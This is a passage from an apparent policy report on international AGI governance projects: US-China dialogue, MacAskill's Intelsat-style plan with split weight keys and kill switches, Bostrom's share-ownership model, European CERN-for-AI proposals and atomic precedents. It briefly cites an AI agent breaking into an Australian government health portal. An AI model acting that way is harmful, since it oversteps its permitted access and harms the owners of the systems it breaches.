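The authors hope the United States and China might champion the treaty together, and they suggest Singapore as a site partly because it has good relations with both. China would have to stop its own laboratories from training frontier models, make its cloud companies refuse large computing jobs, and let other members check compliance. Its best researchers could continue such work only at a foreign site. The United States would have to accept the same terms, and it has more to give up because its companies are ahead.

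The proposal leaves political feasibility aside. It envisions the United States and a few other countries banning large training runs at home first, then turning those bans into a treaty. If China stayed out, the members could deny it chips, but they would have stopped their own companies' large training runs while Chinese companies continued theirs.

A dialogue announced in September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, is the closest the U.S. and Chinese governments have come to the necessary diplomacy. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts. The governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, to hold the next exchange by November, and to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. The texts differ mainly in the dialogue's name, which is the Super Intelligence Dialogue in Washington's text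 and the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in Beijing's.

The channel is still vague. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share. In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, much as an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. Triolo thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The Super Intelligence Force's October instruction to American laboratories is an early version of that.

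In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two sides were setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That exchange would be the part of the dialogue closest to joint technical work. But as of 19 November, the two sides had not yet settled the channel's details, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, from the Brazilian magazine Veja.

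Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. On the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, records Beijing's objections.

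Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. An incident channel requires much less of both countries than MAGIC, because they can keep training whatever models they like while they use it.

### The satellite consortium behind MacAskill's plan

MacAskill avoids the problem by starting without China. His model is Intelsat, whose history he and Rose Hadshar describe in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s, the United States was far enough ahead in communications satellites to build a global network alone, but it chose to have partners. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first man into space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick victory that would also impress developing countries. His officials expected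 that AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, would otherwise build a private system that served only rich countries.

Congress authorized a new company, COMSAT, in 1962. Two years later, the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to develop the technology. Votes were based on expected telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%.

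On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European votes. After 60 days of deadlock over matters such as budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5%, and the Europeans could no longer block the decision. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

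The Europeans accepted American dominance because the agreements were temporary. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States wanted control of early choices, such as the type of satellite. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973, four years after the network reached every continent. They capped the American vote at 40% and moved management away from COMSAT.

MacAskill borrows nearly all of this: a small group of founders, votes weighted by investment, companies hired to do the work, and an interim treaty. The interim treaty may be the hardest part to repeat. A country that expects its lead to shrink has a reason to accept less influence later in exchange for control now, but MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that a country with a growing lead in AI might refuse. Giving up a majority in a superintelligence project would also be a far greater sacrifice for the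 United States than giving up its majority in a telephone system was in 1973.

### How Intelsat for AGI would work

Five of the nine founding members (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but is not a founder, because MacAskill hopes that China will join later. Taiwan and China could both buy equity as ordinary members.

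Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 operations. That limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, and about two and a half times the largest run that Berg and Ho knew of in July 2025. Members would also have to let inspectors confirm that the model could not do much of the work of AI research by itself. MacAskill is most worried about AI that builds better AI, so Forethought's draft treaty leaves more room for private development than MAGIC does.

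Countries that stay outside but respect the limit would be "in good standing" and would receive cheap access to the project's models, some of its equity, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that ignored the limit would lose all trade in AI with the members, though whether anyone could detect a secret training run is a separate problem.

The project would own its models but contract one or more companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to build them. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

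MacAskill's central idea is to give America's partners real influence over a few decisions and leave daily management to the United States. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains why those decisions matter. If superintelligence follows soon after AGI, the first project to build it might grow into something like a world government, and the project's founding rules would become its constitution. The same argument favours an interim treaty, because nobody should write permanent rules of that kind in a hurry.

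### Counting the votes

With 52% of the equity, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, according to MacAskill's summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which company gets the contract, what values the model must have, when to release its weights, which countries are in good standing, and whether to amend the treaty.

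Suppose the members vote on whether to release a model's weights. The United States has 52 of the 100 points of equity, the eight other founders have 15 between them, and countries in good standing have 10. The remaining 23 are for sale to new members, including companies, but companies cannot vote.

If all 100 points count, the United States needs 15 more to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders together have exactly 15. If one of them refused, the United States would probably need votes from countries outside the founding group.

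If companies buy all 23 points, and these drop out of the count because they carry no votes, the United States holds 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%. That gives it a two-thirds majority on its own, so only the founders' rule restrains it. It would still need the support of five other founders, so any four could block it.

| Equity that counts | US share of the votes | Points the US still needs for two-thirds |
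|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0% | 15 |
| 77 points, without the 23 for sale | 67.5% | None |
| 67 points, also without the 10 for countries in good standing | 77.6% | None |

The draft treaty doesn't specify which count is right. Vote share is "in proportion to equity" and companies get no voting rights, but no clause covers equity without votes. MacAskill's summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, which fits a count of 100. But two-thirds of "vote share" most naturally means two-thirds of the votes that somebody can cast. The draft also leaves unclear whether the 10 points for countries in good standing carry votes, so the table has a third row.

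MacAskill's summary and table include the founders' rule, but the treaty clause on major decisions does not. With a count of 77 and no founders' rule, the United States alone could release the weights, declare another country to be in bad standing, or rewrite the treaty. The omission is almost certainly a slip, and MacAskill calls the text "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". But a government joining on these terms would want its lawyers to fix that clause first.

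Countries could partly solve the problem by buying equity. If they bought just two of the 23 points and companies bought the rest, the American share would be 52 out of 79, slightly less than two-thirds. But the project would sell the 23 points in stages to pay for successive training runs, so most of them would be unsold at first. Unless the treaty counted unsold equity or included the founders' rule, the United States could start with complete control, just when the members had to choose a contractor and decide what values the AI should have.

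### Splitting the key to the weights

Voting rights give members little control if one of them can take the model for itself. MacAskill wants the founders to encrypt the weights so that nobody can read them unless six of the nine agree. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, he suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for this.

For example, three people want to protect the number 7 so that any two of them can recover it, but none can do so alone. They pick a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and each person receives one point on it, either (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two people can combine their points to work out the line and find the 7. A person with only one point learns nothing about the number, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere.

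For a six-of-nine scheme, the founders would replace the line with a curve:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret, and a₁ to a₅ are random numbers. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points determine all six unknowns, while five points are compatible with every possible value of s. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that even the size of a share gives nothing away.)

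Each share is as large as the secret, so splitting the weights this way would give every founder a file as big as the model. It is more practical to encrypt the weights with an ordinary key, which is a fairly short number, and split the key. The founders would have to generate that key jointly, or trust whoever generated it not to keep a copy.

The scheme would protect a finished model in storage very well. If American soldiers occupied the data centre while the members were debating whether to deploy a model, they would be unable to read the file, because the American share would be useless without five others. Four founders could also block all access by withholding their shares, which gives them the same blocking power as they have under the founders' voting rule.

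But a model has to be decrypted to run, because the chips compute with the actual weights, and training changes those weights at every step. A project that was training AGI, or using one model to help build the next, would have readable weights on its machines at all times. Whoever controlled the building and could give orders to the engineers could copy them. Even SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale of protection, would not necessarily help, because it is meant to keep thieves out, and the danger here is a project member that already has access.

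### Whether kill switches would help

MacAskill also wants kill switches in the data centres, with access for the leaders of every founding member, in case the United States takes full control after creating AGI. If each leader could use the switches alone, a single member such as New Zealand could halt the whole project over a trade dispute.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a version that avoids this. Each participating country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six governments would have to stop sending messages before the machines shut down. A government that seized a data centre and cut its cables to block a stop order would also block the messages that keep the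 machines running.

For this to work, the machines must be built so that even someone who physically possesses them cannot remove the check. A government that seized a data centre would have skilled engineers and perhaps help from the company that built the system. The foreign members would need to be confident that bypassing the check would take months, because a government with AGI might need only a short time.

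A kill switch also wouldn't stop the United States from copying the decrypted weights and running them in data centres that belong to American companies. Those companies would still own huge numbers of chips, because the treaty limits frontier training but not ordinary commercial use. The switch would discourage seizure, since the United States would lose the use of the project's own hardware, but it cannot prevent seizure. It would be a much better deterrent if the project owned most of the world's AI chips.

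MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. He mentions a milder variant in which each founding country owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. Britain could then destroy its chips if the project broke the rules, but the United States would keep its own and continue the project.

### Why the United States might join or refuse

MacAskill tells American readers that his plan would help the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". The United States would run the project from day to day and acquire a monopoly that it could not easily get alone. The other founders would share the cost, but in proportion to their equity, so all eight together would contribute less than a third as much as the United States. Their contribution is not a strong inducement, because American companies are already spending on the scale of the Apollo program.

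Recruiting talented researchers is a better reason for a joint project. Foreign researchers might not want to help one country become wholly dominant, and some of the best American researchers might refuse to work for a purely American government project, especially under a president they disliked. MacAskill thinks an international project would gain access to foreign talent and recruit the best Americans more easily. He also expects those Americans to accept burdensome security more willingly in an international project.

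Chips give the allies most of their bargaining power. In the 1960s the United States needed other countries' consent for satellite ground stations, but not their technology. For AI it depends on TSMC in Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML, both of which MacAskill and Hadshar describe as currently irreplaceable. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines for printing advanced chips, or to sell them to China. This threat would weaken once the United States had built its own industry or had enough chips to finish AGI. MacAskill therefore wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate, as the Europeans did with Intelsat.

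He also lists harsher threats, including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, and admits that they are far outside what anyone would now expect. They become more plausible if governments believe that AGI is close and that whoever lacks it will lose all power. In that case, he expects the United States to make larger sacrifices for the project. But an American president who believed the same would also value sole control more, and might refuse the allies the share they demanded.

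A president could also refuse for more ordinary reasons. Nine governments might decide slowly and fall behind a competitor. AGI will have far more military uses than satellites, and American export law made it difficult even for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. More members would also mean more places from which the technology could be stolen. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that it might be impossible to stop the technology spreading from a multilateral project, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. MacAskill and Hadshar would reduce the risk by giving full technical access only to a few founders, perhaps only the Five Eyes. Limiting access to the Five Eyes would exclude the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and the three other chip suppliers. The cooperation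 of these four countries is the main thing the United States would gain from the project.

The United States is unlikely to join soon under its current policy. A president who rejects "globalist regulation" would have to put American companies' largest training runs under an international organisation, although one with an American majority. MacAskill has also become less sure that the plan is desirable. He writes in a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI* that he now thinks it more likely that automating AI research will speed up progress only moderately, and that companies will solve alignment for commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for an emergency monopoly.

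### Bostrom's alternative: sell shares to everyone

Bostrom proposes sharing AGI internationally without an international project. Private companies would continue to develop it, but anyone in the world could buy shares in them. In his main example, an American firm called AGI Corp lists on the stock market, and foreign governments, including rivals such as China, can each buy up to perhaps 20%. The US government could still regulate the company, block an unsafe product and insist on vetting technical staff, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell.

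Bostrom trusts this arrangement more than a new treaty because property law is old and many powerful people depend on it. A senator with AGI Corp shares in her pension has a reason to oppose a seizure. Multinational companies use the same tactic when they bring in prominent local families as co-investors for expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts.

Bostrom also argues that a stock market would distribute AGI more fairly than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. If they owned a national project in equal shares and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal but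 slightly less so than the national project. This is a stronger argument against a US-only project than against Intelsat for AGI, because MacAskill would reserve equity for every country in good standing, including those too poor to buy shares.

Shares of profit and shares of control can also differ. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000, which the company might allocate to its founders. If the founders held 1% of the shares in that form and the public held the other 99% with one vote each, the founders would have 91% of the votes (1,000 of 1,099). Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objects that the plan seems to legitimise extra influence for founders and early investors, and a share structure like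 this one could give founders that influence.

Foreign shareholders would face much the same danger as MacAskill's junior members, since a later government could break the promise not to nationalise. Bostrom therefore suggests placing data centres and copies of the weights abroad and, if necessary, installing the kill switches. He thinks the chance to invest would leave China feeling a little less urgency than a national project would, but he does not expect China to abandon its own AGI efforts. He concedes that China might be more willing to close its laboratories for an intergovernmental project than for an American company.

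His model also leaves open whether one company or several would build AGI. Several companies would continue to race each other, while choosing one would require the government to suppress or merge the others, as in a national project. If progress became very fast, he expects ordinary regulation would be too slow, so officials might have to work inside the company.

The main advantage of Bostrom's plan is that much of it already exists. Intelsat's interim agreements took two years to negotiate after Congress had acted, which MacAskill and Hadshar consider quick, whereas a German pension fund can already buy shares in Alphabet, Google DeepMind's owner. But a small group holds the controlling stake in Alphabet, so the fund would share in the profits from a superintelligent Gemini without being able to stop its release.

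## Joint projects without the United States and China: CERN for AI and the bridge-power blueprint

Governments that do not want a junior role in Intelsat for AGI could try to build frontier AI without the United States or China. They would not need a treaty with either country, but they would start without a leading laboratory and with a small share of the world's AI chips. European proposals of this kind are usually named after CERN, though they follow fewer of its rules than the name suggests.

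### CERN's rules and what the AI plans do with them

European governments founded CERN in 1954. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, they chose Switzerland so that the laboratory would be neutral and accessible to other countries. CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Member states pay in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. CFG notes that they also commit to at least seven years of funding. Other countries can join as associate members or observers.

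These rules work for particle physics because nobody loses much by publishing. Italy's share in the discovery of the Higgs boson lost no value when American physicists read the paper. A frontier AI laboratory has more to lose, because its most valuable possession is a file of model weights that a thief could copy, while CERN's is a 27-kilometre particle accelerator.

The two main plans for a project without the United States and China are CFG's institute and a "blueprint" for a wider coalition. Both keep CERN's central idea, that several governments pool money for something none could afford alone, but drop or weaken most of CERN's other rules.

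| | CERN | CFG's institute | Bridge-power blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly European states | EU and associated European states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Mid-sized AI powers, not listed |
| Money | Member states, by national income | The EU, governments and companies | Governments, in money, chips, data or staff |
| Votes | One per state | Partly by investment | Left to the founders |
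| Military use | None | European security is an aim | Stronger armed forces are an aim |
| Publication | Required | Depends on how dangerous the work is | Left to the founders |

### The institute CFG would build

CFG wants an institute that would "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. It should eventually be able to advance the world's best systems, and should help Europe's economy from the beginning. The economic goal could easily crowd out the scientific one, so CFG would reserve at least a quarter of the computing power and staff budget for basic research, such as working out what goes on inside a neural network.

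The research would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would first go through a three-month trial in which they defend their plans before independent experts. They would then run projects of five to seven years, award grants and choose partners with little interference. CFG would be content if only one programme in ten met its goal.

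Each member government would appoint a political representative to the board, which would choose the executive director and make the most important decisions by a weighted supermajority. Companies could advise but not vote. Partial members would pay less than full members and take part only in less sensitive work. The institute could expel a member for passing technology to outsiders, although that member would keep what it had already learned.

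CFG estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. In their earlier article, Reddel and Pataki estimated that the institute would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, in at most five linked campuses, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. AI chips last about four years, so the governments would soon have to pay to replace many of them.

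CFG would set up the institute as a *joint undertaking*, a body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to do research with companies. A new treaty organisation like CERN could take years to negotiate, whereas EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's public supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But European auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff and had missed its recruitment target. CFG warns against copying EuroHPC's restrictive hiring rules and nationality requirements.

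The legal form also makes it harder to include every country CFG wants, such as Switzerland, which it counts among the natural founding members. Membership is possible for non-EU countries, since Britain takes part in EuroHPC through its association with EU research programmes. But a Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the Commission's own "CERN for AI" initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic.

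### The bridge-power blueprint

In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed a partnership that could extend well beyond Europe. Their paper, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), addresses "AI bridge powers", countries that have substantial talent, data and chips but cannot sustain frontier development alone.

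They report that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Their chart, based on Epoch AI's catalogue of computing clusters, shows the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. The catalogue covers only clusters that Epoch could identify, so the real totals are higher.

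This gap forces the countries that are behind to choose between what the blueprint calls dependency and weakness. If a health ministry uses an American model in its hospitals, the supplier or the US government can read the data, raise the price or cut off the service. If the ministry refuses foreign models, its hospitals fall behind. Models that anyone can download partly solve this problem, but some licences forbid military use, and Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to stop the release of the most capable models.

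The economic argument for pooling is straightforward. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same whether one country uses it or twenty. The partners could therefore split the training bill and each pay for their own use. Abecassis and colleagues count on these resources:

- **Chips.** Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 processors, and the EU plans five "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027.
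- **Researchers.** Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.
- **Data.** The partners could share the cost of having experts label and clean training data, which frontier companies now pay for separately.

The figure for researchers is less encouraging than it looks because it includes emigrants, such as a French scientist who has spent twenty years in California. It would also include researchers in Russia, whom the partnership would presumably not recruit. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" the emigrants with good salaries, large computers and a project they can believe in.

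The blueprint leaves much of the governance open, and the founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. It describes a few core facilities rather than one in every country, managers who can act quickly under the supervision of member states, and contributions in money or in kind. To build a first model, members could begin by renting computing power, then combine their own data centres for the first stage of training, while many small teams look for methods that need less computing power. Abecassis and colleagues think existing and planned capacity could probably produce frontier models "in the next few years", but they give no date and say keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment.

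### What governments have paid for

Official support began in February 2025, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion in public and private money. She presented it as a way to replicate CERN's success, but Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan* shows that only €20 billion was for AI gigafactories, and that the initial finance would come from existing EU programmes. The European Commission (2025) also promised a European AI Research Council to pool resources.

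The gigafactories have progressed slowly for a plan with a 2027 deadline. In December 2025, a month after the blueprint had counted on them, the Commission and the European Investment Bank signed an agreement to help finance five. Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality* reported that the formal call for projects would open only in January or February. Firm contracts for public machines are for smaller sums. The LUMI-AI supercomputer, which should start operating in 2027, costs €387.8 million, according to Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory*, or about 1.5% of what CFG would spend on data centres.

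In June 2026, the Commission also chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) quotes a commissioner's claim that the model will "match the best". That ambition is hard to reconcile with the prize, which is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, according to *Sovereign Compute* (aicentral, 2026).

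On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the closest step to a joint laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes it as a non-profit laboratory owned by a public consortium, which other states may join. The French presidency values the resources for its first phase at more than €1 billion. Companies including the American chipmaker AMD have pledged €800 million of this over five years, but part of that is computing time and engineering help. The organisers expect the laboratory to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

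The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, which equals about 11,400 processors running day and night. If they were H100s, each performing about 10^15 operations per second and doing useful work 40% of the time, a year's allocation would yield about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. That is roughly a third of the largest training run Berg and Ho knew of in July 2025. Newer chips would perform several times as many operations, but the laboratory would have to divide the hours among many projects.

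Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* lists models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for scientific discovery among EFAI's research subjects, and the founders do not intend to copy the leading chatbots. This agenda fits the blueprint's advice to look for advances that don't depend on matching American spending. The other half of the blueprint is the money to train a very large model if one of those advances works, and the agenda doesn't supply it.

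### What reaching the frontier would cost

Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They assume that costs will keep growing at past rates, 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times a year for clusters. A coalition of rich countries could afford these sums, but the sums cover only one run and one cluster, and a leading laboratory may pay for several of each in a year.

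The projection puts the leading cluster at $5.7 billion in 2026, but by then it already looked low. Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent the Colossus cluster. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $725 billion that year.

Leicht, a policy analyst who is sceptical of such projects, set out to price one that could succeed. He wrote in June 2026, just after the US government had used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5, the leading model at the time. By his account, Washington was worried about domestic cybersecurity and had hardly thought about the allies who lost access. He estimates that a frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years:

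| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit opposition at home | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Public supercomputers and rented chips | $25 billion |
| Energy | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

Leicht's project would spend $125 billion a year, about ten times CFG's annual budget, though he warns that he is no expert on data centres and vouches only for the order of magnitude. Much of the difference comes from work not included in the price of a final training run. Researchers need chips for failed experiments and AI agents to write and test code. A newcomer has no frontier agents of its own, so it would have to buy them from the companies it was trying to catch.

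Besides the cost, Leicht objects that the US government could stop the project with an export ban, because the chips would come from Nvidia. It could also offer one member, such as Britain, data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the whole coalition threatens to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and other essential supplies if Washington blocks the chips. He hopes the threat would lead Nvidia to lobby for the project, because its own business depends on those supplies. He still calls it a highly risky bet. It works best while American officials expect the project to fail, because they would have more reason to stop it if they thought it might succeed.

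Voters in the member countries might stop the project sooner. A first frontier model could take two years, and in that time people might pay more for electricity and lose their jobs to AI while their governments spent hundreds of billions on developing more of it. Leicht's budget includes $80 billion for electricity subsidies, compensation for people the project harms and money for towns that host data centres. He calls these measures bribes, and he doesn't expect real governments to take the risk.

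Leicht also rejects the compromise of a cheaper project that stays several months behind the leaders. He argues that a slightly worse model would not make Europe safe if the United States withheld its best ones, and would be unnecessary if Europe could still buy them. Abecassis and colleagues had taken the opposite view of partial success in the blueprint seven months earlier, writing that the investment is "not all-or-nothing" because even a partnership that missed the frontier would leave its members with better researchers, data and infrastructure. But they agree with Leicht that only models competitive with the frontier would free members from dependency and weakness.

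Leicht's dilemma doesn't account for sudden losses of access like the one he describes. A ministry that lost its American model overnight would be glad to have a European model six months behind, even one that could never win a war. Leicht does accept that followers are useful where frontier capability doesn't matter. A modest project can therefore be worth its price as insurance, but its supporters should ask for money on that basis and stop promising that it will match the best models.

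### Open science and guarded weights

A laboratory whose models could help a terrorist or a hostile army could not take on CERN's duty to publish. CFG's proposal therefore divides the institute into two security tiers. Programmes in the lower tier would usually work openly with universities and companies across Europe. Those in the upper tier would handle results with possible military or criminal uses, such as new methods of cyberattack, and would almost always use in-house teams, with very little outside collaboration. The institute's leaders would assign each programme to a tier before it began, and only full members would have access to upper-tier models.

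The institute would sort finished models in a similar way. It would publish the weights of relatively harmless models and license the weights of riskier ones to approved companies. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet. Licensing looks weakest, because every licensee would hold a copy and a thief would need to break into only the least careful of them.

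Research is harder to sort than finished models. CFG lists more reliable reasoning as a subject for basic research, but a method that makes a model reason more reliably usually makes it more capable as well. If an open programme at a dozen universities discovered such a method, it would be too late to keep the method secret by moving the programme into the upper tier.

CFG expects that advances in AI might eventually force the institute to require widespread security clearances, stricter vetting or more work at a central site. It wants the board to agree in advance on what would trigger these changes, which is sensible because members would otherwise have to negotiate in a crisis. But national governments issue clearances, so the founders would also have to decide whether, for example, an engineer with a Canadian clearance could enter a laboratory in Germany.

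Abecassis and colleagues leave most of this to the founders. Members could regularly share research findings, and the founding agreement would have to cover industrial secrets as well as patents, because frontier developers rely mainly on secrecy. Different levels of participation would account for national security risks. The blueprint also presents transparency as a way to attract researchers unhappy with secretive companies, though some of them might be less keen to join if they had to work in a guarded facility.

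Leicht would hire most of the engineers from American laboratories, partly because they know those laboratories' methods. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage". The project would then have to prevent similar leaks of its own methods. He also expects this source of knowledge to disappear as American laboratories divide their staff into separate compartments.

European governments have so far avoided the problem by choosing work they can share. EUROPA's model will be open. CERN itself is building a model called Flare with the French company Mistral. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* describes Flare as trained on simulated particle collisions, for all physicists to use. EFAI's founders also favour open science, though Libnanews reports that they have not yet settled the licences for models and weights. A project loses little by publishing its work while it is behind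 the frontier, because better models already exist elsewhere.

That would change if the coalition built a frontier model. It would then have to keep out American spies as well as Chinese ones, which calls for something near SL5. Its chips would still be American. CERN is a poor precedent for partners who must share a dangerous technology and keep it from everyone else. The European uranium company Urenco is a better one, because its members had to do both.

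### Another racer or something to bargain with

Abecassis and colleagues expect a frontier model to give bridge powers "valuable cards" in negotiations over AI. They argue that the partnership need not lead the field, because a strong model of its own would help it resist rules that Washington or Beijing tried to impose. The partnership might also encourage other laboratories to behave better by attracting researchers who care about safety.

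For example, the members might offer to stop training if the United States and China accepted inspections. The offer would have value only if the superpowers feared or wanted the model, so the partnership would first have to come close to the frontier. By then it would be a third competitor, and American companies could cite it as another reason not to slow down. They could also cite the blueprint itself, which promises members stronger armed forces and warns that the time to act is running out. The founders could make the bargaining purpose more credible by stating in the agreement the terms on which they would stop training or merge into a larger project.

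The coalition can already use its chipmaking machines as leverage, whether or not it ever trains a frontier model. Leicht points out that his coercion shield would use this leverage to keep the project going, so members couldn't use it to get anything else. They might do better to trade it for votes and safeguards in a project that includes the United States, as MacAskill suggests.

None of these dangers is pressing at EFAI's size. The US government has little reason to block a laboratory with the equivalent of 11,400 processors, no American company will speed up because of it, and no one would offer much to have it closed. But a later joint project could use the engineers EFAI trains and the data centres that governments build for it. Intelsat for AGI, for example, would put half its computing power outside the United States, and its members would need sites to house it.

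## Two atomic precedents: the Anglo-American break of 1946 and Urenco

Two groups of governments have already tried to share a dangerous technology among themselves while keeping it from everyone else. The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb together during the Second World War, but they stopped sharing most of their knowledge in 1946 and did not fully resume until 1958. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and the company they created, Urenco, still does so. Both partnerships lost secrets to insiders, but only the wartime one broke up, and an American secrecy law was a major reason.

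### The Manhattan Project as a partly joint project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, divided the work into compartments so that people knew only what their own jobs required. Most workers at the uranium plants in Tennessee did not know they were helping to make a bomb. The main exception was Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the weapons. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, let the scientists discuss the whole problem because he thought they would solve it faster that way.

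Britain had started its own bomb research earlier. On 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec to combine the two countries' efforts. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) calls the work by its British code name, Tube Alloys. Each side promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling anyone else about it. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the programme and divide up scarce materials.

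The agreement itself compartmentalized information. Committee members and their technical advisers could see everything, but other scientists could exchange information only with people "engaged in the same sections of the field". The committee would decide case by case what to share about the design and operation of large plants. As a result, the British physicists at Los Alamos learned a great deal about how a bomb works, but Britain learned much less about how to produce the plutonium for one.

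Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, came to the United States with the British scientists in December 1943 and moved to Los Alamos the following August. He worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb, and gave the details to Soviet intelligence. Groves had accepted British assurances that these scientists had passed security checks, so the project depended on British vetting to catch Fuchs.

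At least two Americans at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, were also passing secrets to the Soviet Union. A rule that admitted only Americans would have excluded Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass, so his case doesn't establish that foreign partners are the weak point of a secret project.

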